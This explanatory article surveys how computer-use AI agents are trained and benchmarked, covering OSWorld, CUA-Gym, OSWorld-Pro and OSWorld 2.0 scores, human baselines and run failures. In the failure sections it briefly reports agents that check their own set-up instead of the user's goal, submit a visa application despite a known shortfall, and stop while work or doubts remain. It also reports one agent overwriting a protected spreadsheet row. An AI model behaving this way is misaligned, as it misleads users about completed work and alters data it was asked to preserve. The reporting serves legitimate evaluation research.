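| 80% | 0.12% | 98% |
| 90% | 4.2% | 50% |
| 95% | 21% | 2% |

At 50% per action, the agent would need about a billion attempts for one success. If each attempt took a minute, two thousand computers running nonstop would produce roughly one success a year. As with the earlier calculation for a series of clicks, real software is more forgiving, but the general pattern holds.

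Suppose now that one attempt in sixteen does succeed. *Qwen-CUA* scores each attempt against others at the same task:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

Here $\bar{r}$ is the average reward of the sixteen attempts and $\sigma_r$ is its standard deviation. With one reward of 1 and fifteen of 0, the successful attempt gets $A = 3.87$ and each failure gets $-0.26$. Every action in an attempt gets the attempt's score. If an agent takes 29 correct actions and then fails by pressing "Save draft", all thirty actions are marked down as much as those of an agent that went wrong immediately. Pointless detours in the successful attempt are marked up too. These errors average out only over many attempts. If all sixteen attempts fail or all succeed, every $A_i$ is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

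Developers usually start with imitation to raise the chance of a correct action, then move to trial and error on tasks of suitable difficulty. The *Qwen-CUA* team had the model attempt each candidate task eight times and kept those it solved between one and seven times. Lv and colleagues favour tasks with a success rate near 50% and give a task the model solves one time in ten only about a quarter as much weight. When attempts fail, their system finds the first step where the agent went wrong and turns the intermediate goals into separate, easier tasks.

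Another remedy, used in *PRO-CUA* (2026), is to have a second model grade candidate actions one at a time, so that even a failed attempt can show which actions were good. The method beat plain imitation of successful sessions on three sets of web tasks. Wang and colleagues distrust rewards based on a model's judgement, because such rewards are noisy and can make training unstable. However, a model can grade tasks for which nobody has written a checking program.

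### Small web pages and 6,300 hours of practice

World of Bits, a training platform that Shi, Karpathy and colleagues published in 2017, already combined most of these ideas. Its agents received a web page's code and pixels and sent back mouse and keyboard actions. The best-known part is MiniWoB, a collection of small web tasks such as pressing a named button or filling in a short form. According to the 2024 survey *Generalist Virtual Agents*, the agents could click within an area of 160 by 160 pixels, choose from five mouse operations, including "do nothing", and press one key at a time.

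At that size, trial and error can work, because a button of 40 by 20 pixels fills 3% of the area and random clicking hits it within a few dozen tries. Longer tasks were harder. *User-Like Bots for Cognitive Automation* (2023) reports that the agents completed some tasks but scored low compared with people. Shi and colleagues had recorded 17 hours of human sessions, but agents that only imitated them solved just 5% more tasks than agents acting at random.

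Later researchers made the problem easier by letting agents act directly on elements in the page code, arranging tasks from easy to hard, or restricting the actions available at each step. *A Data-Driven Approach for Learning to Control Computers* (Humphreys, Raposo and colleagues, 2022) went back to the mouse and keyboard and to the original mixture of imitation and reinforcement learning. The DeepMind team paid 77 people to practise the 104 tasks of MiniWoB++, an extended version of MiniWoB, and collected over 2.4 million demonstrations in about 6,300 hours.

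The resulting agent matched the average human score across the whole set. Imitation alone and trial and error alone both fell well short. On the hardest form, a flight booking with more than 1.9 billion possible variations, demonstrations brought the agent close enough to success to start receiving rewards. With only a thousandth of the demonstrations, about six hours' worth, the agent did no better than one that learned from rewards alone.

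The result has a serious weakness as evidence about human interfaces, because the agent received the page code as well as the picture. Its performance fell by 75% without the code. Even the shapes drawn on MiniWoB++ pages appear in the code, and Humphreys and colleagues note that this would not be true of ordinary software. So the agent acted like a person at a keyboard but got most of its information from code that people don't see.

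Since then, pretraining has replaced most of this practice. Humphreys and colleagues had about 23,000 demonstrations per task, while Cheng and colleagues trained SeeClick, which works from screenshots, with 50. *Language Models can Solve Computer Tasks* (2023) put a description of the permitted actions into a language model's prompt and asked it for the next action. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, four general models from Anthropic and OpenAI completed between 82% and 91% of MiniWoB++ tasks using screenshots and text. These tasks have been public for years, so the companies may have trained on them.

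### From UI-TARS to an open recipe

By 2025, developers were training large models specifically to operate screens. UI-TARS, an open agent, combined large collections of interface data with written reasoning and repeated rounds of practice, according to *Beyond Task Completion*. OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent, released the same year, scored 31.3% on the OSWorld benchmark with up to 50 steps per task, according to Lv and colleagues. Its training method is proprietary. Research groups described their methods much more fully in 2026, after early attempts had shown the limits of training on stored sessions. *EvoCUA* (2026), which reached 56.7% on OSWorld, attributes part of its remaining gap with closed models to learning from such sessions alone.

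*CUA-Gym* addresses the shortage of tasks that a program can check. For the taxi claim, its method would run like this:

1. An AI agent sets up the portal with no claim in it. On a second virtual machine it builds the finished state, with the correct claim on file.
2. Another agent reads the instruction, inspects both machines and writes the checking program. It cannot see the scripts that built them.
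3. A coordinating agent runs the check on both machines and sends the work back until the check tells them apart.
4. Several language-model votes and a trial run by a capable agent weed out tasks that are ambiguous or impossible.

The agent that writes the check has to work from the instruction because, as Wang and colleagues explain, an agent that both sets up the task and writes the check tends to check its own set-up instead of the user's goal. For the taxi claim, it might look for a particular file that the set-up script had left behind.

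Live websites are poor places to practise because they require log-ins, limit traffic and can't be reset between attempts. The team therefore had AI agents build 94 imitation web applications, which it used alongside 16 desktop programs. The method produced 32,112 tasks with checks across these 110 environments.

Training used part of this stock. The models first copied 3,578 successful sessions recorded from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, then practised on 10,858 tasks. On OSWorld-Verified, a corrected edition of OSWorld, a 35-billion-parameter model improved from 54.5% to 62.1%, and a 397-billion-parameter model from 62.2% to 72.6%. The smaller model scored about 53% after imitation, slightly below its starting score, so its gain came from the practice. Each of the largest runs took place only once, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

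The agent also learned to send several actions in one turn, such as "File", "Export" and "PDF", although nobody had rewarded this directly. Its sessions became 33% to 45% shorter with no loss in performance. It grouped actions when their results were predictable and kept checking the screen when they were uncertain, such as after a request to a server. Wang and colleagues attribute this behavior to the limit on steps, because an attempt that runs out of steps receives a lower reward.

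*Qwen-CUA* extends the approach to about 40,000 checkable tasks. Its main reinforcement-learning run used 512 high-end graphics processors for about five days. Each of its 1,000 updates drew on up to 2,048 attempts, about two million in all, and the average score on tasks held back from training rose from 0.734 to 0.770. That is a small gain for so much computing, but this was the last of several rounds, and each round began by retraining the model on fresh sessions chosen based on what the previous version had got wrong.

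Training on a much smaller budget can still improve a weak model. Using a single machine with eight processors, Zhou and colleagues raised Qwen3.5-4B's score on desktop tasks from 22.6% to 44.8% by training it to imitate GPT-5.5. Their first attempt to add reinforcement learning brought no further gain. They suspect the model had already learned all it could from those tasks through imitation, and reinforcement learning on a different set of tasks did improve it.

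### Knowing what a control does

Suppose a user wants the top row of a spreadsheet to stay in view while the rest scrolls. A model may be able to click any menu item accurately and still fail because it can't identify "Freeze" as the command it needs. A grounding test may not reveal this problem if the instruction describes the target.

In tests by Zhou and colleagues, two models were about equally good at hitting on-screen targets but not at completing tasks. Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, hit 75.4% of the targets in ScreenSpot-Pro, and GPT-5.5 hit 74.5%. On WebArena, a set of tasks on working copies of websites, Qwen completed 24.5% and GPT-5.5 completed 47.1%. Clicking accuracy is unlikely to explain a gap that large, although GPT-5.5 did lead on a second grounding test. GPT-5.5 may know more about what the controls do, but it may also plan better, and the researchers ran it with reasoning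 switched on and Qwen with reasoning off.

Models learn much of what they need to operate software from the manuals, help pages and forum answers in their pretraining data. GPT-4o's guess that a "new" button sits near a "delete" button is an example of such knowledge. Developers also use written instructions to create training material. AgentTrek, a 2025 system cited in *Qwen-CUA*, produces training sessions by guiding an agent through web tutorials. *CUA-Gym* draws on software documentation to create tasks.

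Exploration is a poor way to learn specialist software. The *Qwen-CUA* team used human recordings for computer-aided design and for Blender, a 3D graphics program, because an agent would struggle to learn what it needs from a score at the end. The table of thirty actions shows why. Someone who doesn't know which of forty commands rounds off an edge is unlikely to find the right one by chance, with the right settings, several times in a row.

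Humphreys and colleagues may have seen a case of this in 2022. Their agent typed well enough in other tasks but scored zero on one that required finding and deleting a file with typed Unix commands. Most of the human participants had never used a Unix terminal and needed training before they did well. Missing knowledge is a plausible explanation for the agent's failure, but the researchers were unsure of the cause.

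### Software the model has not met

The old argument about human interfaces concerns all software, including programs that no developer chose for training. Scores on familiar applications are weak evidence of how an agent would handle those programs. Humphreys and colleagues found that one agent practising all 104 tasks needed less data for each task than separate agents did, so skills carried over between tasks, but all 104 were in the training set. Zhou and colleagues warn that their desktop and mobile gains are not evidence of transfer to unseen applications, because they tested the model on the applications it had trained on.

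*CUA-Gym* offers a cleaner test because none of the WebArena sites were among its 94 imitation applications. Training raised the smaller model's WebArena score from 40.8% to 44.5% and the larger one's from 54.0% to 56.0%. These gains of 3.7 and 2.0 points are smaller than the gains of 7.6 and 10.4 on OSWorld-Verified, whose desktop programs are much closer to the training set. WebArena has 812 tasks, so chance can easily move a score by almost two points. The result is weak evidence of a small effect, at least for the larger model, although Wang and colleagues read it as evidence that skills generalize across browser environments.

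Practice on a wider range of applications may help. In a separate experiment, the same team trained models on 3,000 sessions drawn from either 10 or 80 imitation applications. Using 80 gave a modest improvement on OSWorld-Verified. Doubling the number of sessions across the 80 applications gave a much larger improvement, which does not fit well with the paper's emphasis on variety.

These skills can be uneven, even in specialist models. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, UI-TARS-1.5-7B completed 46.2% of the tasks in WebVoyager, which uses copies of 15 real websites, but only 18.4% of those in MiniWoB++, whose pages are far simpler. EvoCUA-8B completed 5.8% of the tasks in WebVoyager and 56.0% of those in MiniWoB++. This pattern could arise because the models' skills are closely tied to their training environments, or because a harness suits one test better than the other.

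*Qwen-CUA* reports a more encouraging result on macOS, where its agent completed 69.2% of tasks in 25 applications, ahead of GPT-5.5 at 66.7%. The agent had practised on rented cloud machines, but the human recordings could have included Macs, so the system may not have been unfamiliar. When the team put the agent into a Chrome extension for everyday use inside the company, it had problems that the standard tests had missed, including unfamiliar layouts, pages whose state kept changing, and the need to recover from failed actions.

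## Short tasks: how agents came to match people

Many of the training results above are scores on OSWorld, which is also where agents first overtook people. The test has 369 tasks on a real Ubuntu Linux desktop running in a virtual machine. The tasks mostly use everyday programs, such as Chrome, Thunderbird for email, LibreOffice for documents, spreadsheets and slides, and the image editor GIMP. According to *OSWorld*, the tasks come mainly from forums, tutorials and how-to sites. They often start partway through a piece of work, with a file open or a program already running. A typical task is to copy the last two slides in a presentation.

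As in the training described earlier, a program scores only the final state of the computer. If the user asked to delete Amazon's cookies, the program reads the browser's stored cookies and checks whether any from Amazon remain.

Thirty tasks are impossible, usually because they ask for a feature that the program doesn't have, and the agent earns the point by saying so. An agent that called every task impossible would score 8.1%. Most models did worse when the test came out in April 2024. The best, GPT-4 reading the accessibility tree as text, completed 12.2%, and no model working from screenshots alone got above 5.8%. Human testers completed 72.4%, with a median time of 112 seconds per task.

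### Eighteen months of catching up

Simular, a company that builds computer-use agents, reports that its Agent S scored 20.6% in October 2024. A week later Anthropic released its first public computer-use model, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored lower. OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent followed in early 2025 and scored 31.3%.

*Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), by XLANG Lab, the University of Hong Kong group behind OSWorld, describes about 300 faults in the test that outsiders had pointed out. Some tasks had broken because websites had changed. For example, speedtest.net had removed a download that one task required. In other tasks, the checks didn't accept every correct answer. One task asked for double spacing in two paragraphs, and an agent could lose the point over the empty line between them. The group fixed what it could, mostly by changing the checks, and released the result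 as OSWorld-Verified in July 2025. The best system at that point, CoAct-1, scored 60.8% on it.

Two companies have since claimed to be the first to beat the human score. The earlier claim is in AGI, Inc.'s *The World's Most Capable Computer Agent* (2025), which reports a score of 76.3% as of 23 October 2025. The company says it trained the agent on a mixture of synthetic tasks and OSWorld tasks. If those included the test tasks, the score is poor evidence of how well the agent does on other tasks. The result is also missing from Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the OSWorld team's official results from August 2026.

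Simular (2025) announced a score of 72.6% on 16 December and called its Agent S the first to surpass people. The margin was 0.24 points, less than one task. Agent S had ten tries at each task and picked the one that looked best. With a single try, using Claude Opus 4.5, it scored 66.0%. In February, *Agent Alpha* (2026) reported 77.3%, a clearer lead over people, by combining GPT-5.2 with a search through alternative sequences of actions. According to the website Future Humanism, OpenAI's later GPT-5.4 beat GPT-5.2's 47.3% by 27.7 points, which would put it at 75.0%.

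It is fairer to compare a person with a single model that works from the screen, gets one try and has no separate tool for running code. In the official results, the first such entries above the human figure date from 20 April 2026, when Holo3, a specialised model from the company H, averaged 80.4% and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 scored 73.1%. In March, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had scored 72.1%, just below the human figure.

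| Date | System | OSWorld score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | GPT-4, accessibility tree only | 12.2% | *OSWorld* |
| October 2024 | Agent S | 20.6% | Simular |
| July 2025 | CoAct-1, with code | 60.8% | XLANG Lab |
| October 2025 | AGI, Inc.'s agent | 76.3% | AGI, Inc. |
| December 2025 | Agent S, best of ten tries | 72.6% | Simular |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.2 with search | 77.3% | *Agent Alpha* |
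| April 2026 | Holo3 | 80.4% | Yutori |
| July 2026 | Intelligence-Indeed Agent, with code | 90.2% | Yutori |
| August 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 83.4% | Yutori |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% | Yutori |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because the tasks were corrected and the step limit changed. The 2024 models had to finish within 15 steps, while the later official entries mostly had 100. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose from 42.9% with 15 steps to 58.1% with 50 and 62.9% with 100. But even with 15 steps, it scored more than three times as high as anything available at launch, so most of the rise must come from better agents.

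Progress on websites looks slower. The starting scores on the WebArena test were similar. Zhu and Cai give 14.4% for the best GPT-4 agent in the original study and 78.2% for people. In the 2026 tests described in the last section, GPT-5.5 scored 47.1% and the larger *CUA-Gym* model scored 56.0%. Neither score was an attempt at a record, so the best agents may well do better. But GPT-5.5 is a strong model, and in these tests it was still about 30 points below the people in the original study.

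### What is in the 369 tasks

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed OSWorld when the best score was almost 70%. One of its two reviewers inspected every task except eight that involve Google Drive, and the other checked a random sample.

They found the tasks realistic but easy. The median task, such as filling the background layer of an image with green in GIMP, takes six actions. About 12% of tasks take more than 20 actions, and only 5% take more than 50.

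About 15% of the tasks need only a terminal, the window where a user types commands. Some are explicitly about commands, such as one from a user who wants to force-quit a frozen program from the command line. In another 30%, the agent can replace much of the intended clicking with commands and Python scripts. So almost half the tasks require little or no use of a graphical interface.

About 10% of the tasks have errors serious enough to make them invalid, which Epoch AI considers normal for an AI benchmark. One task asks for an average, and the answer key gives 24.93, but the reviewers calculated 25.27. Another asks for rental cars from the 10th to the 11th of next month, and the check requires noon pick-up and return, which the user never mentioned. Other checks are too lenient. When a user whose spreadsheet is zoomed to 260% asks to zoom out a little, the check accepts any reduction, even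 one to an unreadable 10%.

Many more instructions are ambiguous. In one, the user wants the first text box on a slide aligned to the right, which could mean moving the box or moving the words inside it. The two reviewers disagreed about whether the task was fair, and noticed that instructions seemed clearer to whichever of them knew the conventions of slides or code better. Such tasks may be worth keeping, since a human assistant also has to guess what people mean, but they make the score partly a measure of how well an agent guesses.

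The review also found that the test keeps changing. The July 2025 release altered most of the instructions, and the team had changed another 10% by the time of the review. About 10% of the tasks also depend on live websites. In one, the agent must find the cheapest hotel in New York for next weekend on TripAdvisor. The check looks for particular elements at exact places in the page code, so a redesign of the site could make the task unsolvable. An agent's score might therefore rise or fall by a few points from one year to the next even if the agent hasn't changed.

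### Filling in the blank cells

One of the tasks that an agent can script starts with a spreadsheet open in LibreOffice. The user wants every blank cell in the range B1:E30 to take the value of the cell above it. A person would do this with the mouse and keyboard, either by copying values down one gap at a time or with a formula. An agent might do this instead:

1. Look at the window to see which file is open.
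2. Open a terminal and start a Python script that loads the file.
3. Go down rows 2 to 30 in columns B to E, and copy the value from above into each empty cell.
4. Save the file and reload it in LibreOffice.

If B1 holds "North" and the next two cells are empty, the script copies B1 into B2, then B2 into B3. The whole job takes a fraction of a second, and the agent never has to click on a cell.

There is a good case that this agent operated the interface. It had an ordinary desktop, with the same screen and keyboard a person would have, and a terminal is also a human interface, one that programmers use all day. It filled the gaps, as the user wanted. Someone who knew Python and had thirty such sheets to fix would probably write the same script, and nobody would say that they couldn't use a computer.

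But the agent also bypassed the interface. After the first step, it didn't use LibreOffice's cells and menus until it was time to look at the result. This worked because a spreadsheet is a file in a documented format, and openpyxl, a Python package for editing such files, already existed. The old argument was about systems that have only a human interface, so it doesn't apply here. The reimbursement portal, by contrast, keeps its claims on a server that the employee can reach only through the web page. An agent that was good at scripts but bad at screens could fix the spreadsheet but would get stuck at the portal.

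Scripted solutions should count in measuring whether agents can do office work, but not in measuring whether screens keep machines out, so the published scores are too high for the second purpose. The official results record whether a system had code as an extra kind of action, but this doesn't identify every scripted solution. Epoch AI saw agents without any such tool download packages for editing spreadsheets, as Claude Sonnet 4 did when a user wanted contact details collected into a table.

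Some arithmetic puts a limit on how much this could matter. Suppose Claude Fable 5 solved every one of the 45% of tasks that allow commands or scripts, and did them all that way. The rest of its score, 41 points out of 86, must then come from the remaining 55% of the tasks:

$$\frac{86 - 45}{55} \approx 75\%$$

Even if Fable 5 completed every scriptable task, it also completed about three-quarters of the tasks that need the graphical interface, and more if it failed any scriptable ones. This figure is rough because Epoch AI's percentages are rounded and the tasks have changed since, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that agents succeed only by writing code. The same calculation for CoAct-1, which scored 60.8%, gives 29%, so that objection was much stronger in 2025.

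### CoAct-1 with real users

CoAct-1, which mixes code with clicking, also took part in a test with tasks that nobody had prepared in advance. *Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) let people set up a Windows or Ubuntu desktop and type in whatever they wanted done. Two unnamed agents then attempted the task on identical machines. The user watched both recordings, chose the better one and marked each as correct or not. The researchers kept 2,201 votes on 12 agents.

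Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 52.3% of the tasks right and CoAct-1 got 41.8%. On OSWorld-Verified the order is reversed, with about 60% for CoAct-1 and 35.8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers found that CoAct-1 was competitive on technical jobs such as fixing code. On general jobs it often wrote code when a few clicks would have been enough, and when the code failed, users couldn't see why on the screen.

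CoAct-1 joined late and collected only 110 votes, so its 41.8% could easily be off by nine points in either direction. The scores are also out of date, since all the agents compared are from 2025 or earlier. The reversal still suggests that part of CoAct-1's lead on OSWorld came from tasks that happened to suit scripts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better with users than on OSWorld, so the results don't support the idea that real users' tasks are just harder. Its better result may be because people watching a recording judge more leniently than a checking program does.

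### Who the people were

The human testers in *OSWorld* were computer science students with basic computer skills who had not used the software or seen the tasks before. A fair number of tasks took them fifteen minutes or more, and Epoch AI suspects they spent much of this time learning unfamiliar programs such as GIMP.

The students were new to the software, yet they scored about as well in the specialised programs GIMP and VS Code (73.5%) as in the office programs (71.8%) and on tasks that spanned several applications (73.3%). The tasks seem to have limited their scores more than their skill did, since unskilled users would probably have done worst in the specialised programs. Epoch AI similarly guesses that the failures came from some mixture of vague instructions, broken tasks and a lack of motivation.

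If so, the human figure is probably too low for today's test. The students worked on the tasks as they stood in 2024. XLANG Lab later fixed hundreds of faults in the test, but it has kept comparing agents, including those tested in 2026, with the same 72%.

Human scores also depend on who is tested. The same students tried 100 of the WebArena tasks and completed 88%, ten points more than the people in the original WebArena study. With only 100 tasks, chance could explain part of the gap, but ten points is large compared with the leads that companies have announced. Simular announced a lead of 0.24 points, which would have disappeared if the students had completed one more task.

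"Human level" on OSWorld therefore means that an agent does as well as a bright newcomer on chores that take a couple of minutes. That is still useful, because people use unfamiliar software all the time, and the interface was designed to help newcomers. But it is a lower standard than matching an accountant in a spreadsheet program she knows well. Nobody in this literature has measured how such experts score, but if about one task in ten is faulty, an expert might score around 90%. Fable 5's 86.0% would then be close to an expert's score, and a test with that many faults couldn't distinguish the two scores.

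### Marking the steps as well as the result

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a successor with much longer tasks, gives partial credit instead of a pass or fail. In *OSWorld-Pro*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) go further and judge every step. They wrote 305 new tasks and split each into an average of about nine subgoals that must be completed in order. For the taxi claim, these might be opening the form, entering the amount, entering the date, choosing the category and submitting.

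The judge is a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which receives the screenshots from a whole attempt and labels each step's purpose and whether the step finished a subgoal. Its verdicts on whether the agent completed a subgoal matched those of human annotators 94.1% of the time, compared with 95.6% for a second human. It was much worse at recognizing when a subgoal was impossible, so the researchers relied on people for that.

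Claude Opus 5 completed every feasible subgoal in 75.7% of the tasks, compared with its 83.4% on OSWorld. The older Claude Opus 4.8 did best with 77.7%, although with 305 tasks a gap of two points could be chance. The tasks differ from OSWorld's, so the drop in Claude Opus 5's score doesn't isolate the effect of stricter marking. They use 3.45 applications on average, compared with 1.34 in OSWorld, and some run on little-known versions of Linux. The headline score is also still all or nothing, with no credit for a partly completed task.

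The new tasks separated models that had scored similarly on OSWorld. MiniMax M3, an open model, scored 75.2% on OSWorld, a little above the human testers. On OSWorld-Pro it completed 28.9% of the tasks, and only 10.1% of those on unusual Linux desktops, where Opus 5 completed 74.7%. For M3, at least, an above-human score on one familiar desktop was a poor guide to performance on others. It often failed at basic actions such as clicking the cross that closes a window. Wang and colleagues suspect that agents rarely see unusual desktops in training because there is little money in being good at them.

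Judging each step also shows wasted steps. About 86% of Opus 5's steps toward feasible subgoals made some progress, but in one attempt where it completed every subgoal, it spent 59 steps at one point on actions unrelated to the task.

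## Long tasks: keeping track of what the screen does not show

An agent filling in the taxi claim can see nearly everything it needs, because the form shows which boxes are empty and the user's instruction gives the details to enter. But the form might also ask for an employee number, which appears only on a claim from last spring, and an account code, which is on page four of a policy document. While the agent looks for these, a colleague emails to say that the firm has already paid for the taxi. When the agent presses "Submit", the form does not show where the number and code came from or that the taxi has already been paid for.

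A task's hidden state is the set of facts it depends on that the current screen doesn't show. The agent may have seen such a fact two hundred steps ago and need to remember it, or it may have to work out where to look. The fact may have changed since the agent last checked, or only the user may know it. Checking the screen after every action helps an agent recover from a missed click, but it helps much less with hidden state. For example, an expense portal may outline a badly formatted date in red but show no error when the agent enters a valid account code for the wrong kind of expense.

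### 108 workflows with a life outside the window

*OSWorld 2.0* tests agents on 108 workflows with a good deal of hidden state. The median workflow takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, roughly 48 times as long as the median task in the first OSWorld. These times are rough because two annotators each chose a range for every workflow, and the researchers combined the midpoints. If one chose one to two hours and the other two to five, the workflow counts as 137 minutes.

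A small team wrote about 90% of the workflows, after studying tutorials and trying out the software. They built their own versions of 31 web services, including email, a bank and a team chat, so that they could control the contents and reset everything between runs. The files, messages and accounts in a workflow belong to one invented user, and an amount in an email matches the charge at the bank. In ten workflows, something changes while the agent is working, such as when a new message arrives. In six, the agent has to ask the user a question, and a language model that knows only a few facts about the task plays the user.

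Each workflow has an average of 27 checkpoints for the final state of the computer. Programs check most of them, and language models judge the rest, which account for 11.5% of the total score.

### A reimbursement claim in 493 steps

One workflow is a much longer relative of the taxi claim. The user attended NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, gave a talk at Stanford, and wants to claim back the registration fee, flights and accommodation. The instruction says that the receipts are in the inbox, the charges are in the bank account, and the user's personal details are in an earlier expense report. It asks the agent to follow the reimbursement guideline step by step. One recorded attempt went like this:

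| Step | Where | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Guideline | Finds the document open, with email, bank and expense system in browser tabs |
| 9 | Guideline | Reads the account codes, such as 10120 for conference airfare |
| 10 | Email | Finds messages about the conference, the talk, flights and two Airbnb stays |
| 102 | Email | Opens the receipt for four nights in Menlo Park |
| 139 | Expense system | Opens an earlier report for the employee number and cost centre |
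| 249 | Bank | Filters the charges by "Travel" and finds two flights and two stays |
| 274 | Terminal | Runs a script that puts screenshots of the evidence into three Word documents |
| 290 | Expense system | Fills in the header of a new report |
| 492 | Expense system | Submits five expense lines with the three documents attached |

The Menlo Park receipt lists four nights at $461.50, a service fee of $260.61, taxes of $247.38 and then the total of $2,353.99. The agent had to pick out the total and match it to a charge at the bank. The agent read the account codes at step 9 but did not need them until it filled in the new report, about 280 steps later.

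While the agent works, a new email can arrive that requires it to revise the claim and recheck its earlier decisions. An agent that read the inbox at step 10 and never checked it again would file an outdated claim. The evidence also contains an inconsistency that the agent should raise with the user before submitting.

This attempt scored 0.76. The researchers attribute the lost points to what they call minor discrepancies in the location for the daily allowance and to a few images missing from the attachments. An accounts department might well send the claim back for such errors.

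### How 54.8% and 20.6% can describe the same runs

Epoch AI explains that the test reports a binary score, the share of workflows in which every checkpoint passes, and a partial score, the average share of checkpoints met per workflow. The checkpoints carry different weights. Let $w_k$ be the weight of checkpoint $k$, with the weights adding up to 1, and let $c_k$ be 1 if the agent passes it and 0 if it doesn't. Each workflow then contributes

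$$p = \sum_k w_k c_k, \qquad b = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } p = 1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The partial score is the average of $p$ and the binary score is the average of $b$. The reimbursement attempt adds 0.76 to the sum of $p$ and nothing to the sum of $b$. An agent that missed one of 27 equally weighted checkpoints in every workflow would have a partial score of 96% and a binary score of zero.

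In June 2026 XLANG Lab published results for seven models, which worked from screenshots and had up to 500 steps per workflow. The last column below shows the average partial score on unfinished workflows, calculated as $(P-B)/(1-B)$, where $P$ is the overall partial score and $B$ is the binary score.

| Model | Binary | Partial | Partial score on unfinished workflows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | 43% |
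| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | 38% |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 41.5% | 36% |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 22.3% | 19% |
| Kimi 2.6 | 4.6% | 22.1% | 18% |
| Qwen 3.7-Plus | 2.8% | 21.5% | 19% |

Opus 4.8 was ahead of GPT-5.5 mostly because it finished more workflows. The two models got about equally far in the workflows they didn't finish. The checkpoints Opus 4.8 passed were also heavily concentrated in the same workflows. If it had passed each of 27 checkpoints with an independent chance of 54.8%, it would have completed about one workflow in eleven million.

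Completion falls with length. *OSWorld 2.0* breaks down the binary scores of four models by the estimated human time:

| Model | Under 45 min | 45–90 min | 90–137 min | 137–163 min | 163 min or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 24.0% | 19.0% | 16.7% | 4.8% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.0% | 19.0% | 16.7% | 5.0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.0% | 14.3% | 8.3% | 9.5% | 0% |
| MiniMax M3 | 8.0% | 9.5% | 4.2% | 0% | 0% |

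The zeros are weaker evidence than they seem, because the longest group has only 17 workflows. A model that finishes one such workflow in twenty on average would still finish none of the 17 about 42% of the time. The breakdown also leaves out Opus 4.8, the strongest model.

More surprisingly, the left-hand column shows that GPT-5.5 failed to complete three-quarters of the workflows that take a person less than 45 minutes, so length can't be the whole explanation. Of the workflows that take a person less than half an hour, 44% were hard for the agents (an average partial score below 0.3) and only 11% were easy.

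### Stopping too soon

The researchers read the runs to find out what went wrong. Some agents dropped a requirement in the instruction, such as a file format or a file-naming rule. Others missed updates that arrived during the task. In a purchase-order workflow, a chat message changes one of the rules while the agent is working on a different request, and a correction then revises the budget and the permitted vendors. MiniMax M3 picked up most of the early rules and some of the corrections, but it missed a late approval, filled its log with rejected orders, and changed a row it was supposed to leave alone.

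Agents also guessed or carried on when they should have asked the user. In one workflow, the agent applies for a document that supports a US student visa, but the financial certificate on file doesn't cover the required amount. Weaker agents submitted the application anyway. Claude Opus 4.7 noticed the shortfall, asked the user, checked the new certificate and then submitted. It still lost points because the checking program compared values incorrectly.

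That may not be an isolated case. GPT-5.5 labeled 43 of Opus 4.7's 108 attempts, and 46 of its own, as plausibly affected by a mismatch between what the agent had done and what the environment or the checker recorded. People then verified the labels, but the counts are uncertain because a model produced them. They still suggest that the June binary scores were somewhat too low.

The same labels show that GPT-5.5 rarely failed for lack of steps. In 90 of its 108 runs, it stopped with important work or doubts remaining, or without properly checking the result. It ran short of steps or time in only one run. Extra steps do not help an agent that already treats its task as finished. Snorkel AI, a data company that supports the test and publishes an *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard, reports that GPT-5.5 had the same binary score, 13.0%, with 150, 300 or 500 steps.

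Each model spent less than 7% of its activity recovering from mistakes and repairing them, even though the agents made many. In at least 84% of each model's runs, the final result was wrong in some detail.

*OSWorld 2.0* concludes that agents are weakest at recovering hidden state and keeping it up to date, but the raw scores don't show this. Opus 4.7's partial score was 50.4% on workflows with unstated facts and 52.5% on those with many items to track. Both are slightly above its average, and it did worse at editing images and video (44.0%). Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each finished three of the ten workflows that change midway, a higher rate than either achieved overall. The researchers base their conclusion mainly on reading individual runs to decide which difficulty had stopped the agent. That's reasonable, since a workflow can combine several difficulties and an agent may fail before it reaches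 the one of interest. But the finding then depends on their judgement, and ten workflows that change midway are few to base it on.

### Screens that move before the click arrives

In one workflow, an advertisement drifts across a hotel booking page. The agent correctly locates the cross that closes it and clicks, but by then the cross has moved. If the advertisement moves 40 pixels a second and the model takes five seconds to answer, the click lands 200 pixels off. A fresh screenshot doesn't fix this, because it will be just as old by the time the model acts on it.

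This is hidden state on a very short timescale, because the screen changes between the agent's last look at it and its action. The agent can fail here even if its aim is perfect on a grounding test, which uses still images. St. Amant and Zettlemoyer thought the desktop would suit machines because it waits for the user, which these screens do not do. Six of the 108 workflows have such screens. Claude Sonnet 4.6 finished none of the six and met 4.7% of their checkpoints.

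GPT-5.5 finished three of the six workflows, but the way it did so makes the result less impressive than it looks. One workflow involves the Chrome browser's dinosaur game, in which the player jumps over obstacles. GPT-5.5 wrote a script that read the pixels inside the page and pressed the keys, so the model didn't have to react in time itself.

### Through the window or behind it

GPT-5.5 relied mainly on code, APIs or direct changes to files in 77 of the 108 workflows, and mainly on the visible interface in five. Claude Opus 4.7 relied mainly on code, APIs or direct changes to files in 15 workflows and mainly on the visible interface in 29, and it mixed the two approaches in 51.

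Both ways of working can lose track of the task. In the purchase-order workflow, GPT-5.5 edited the data inside the spreadsheet file and overwrote the protected row instead of adding the approved orders below it. Opus 4.7 kept the row intact but missed the late approval. In a slide animation task, GPT-5.5 watched a tutorial and understood the effect, but then produced a series of finished pictures when the user needed editable objects.

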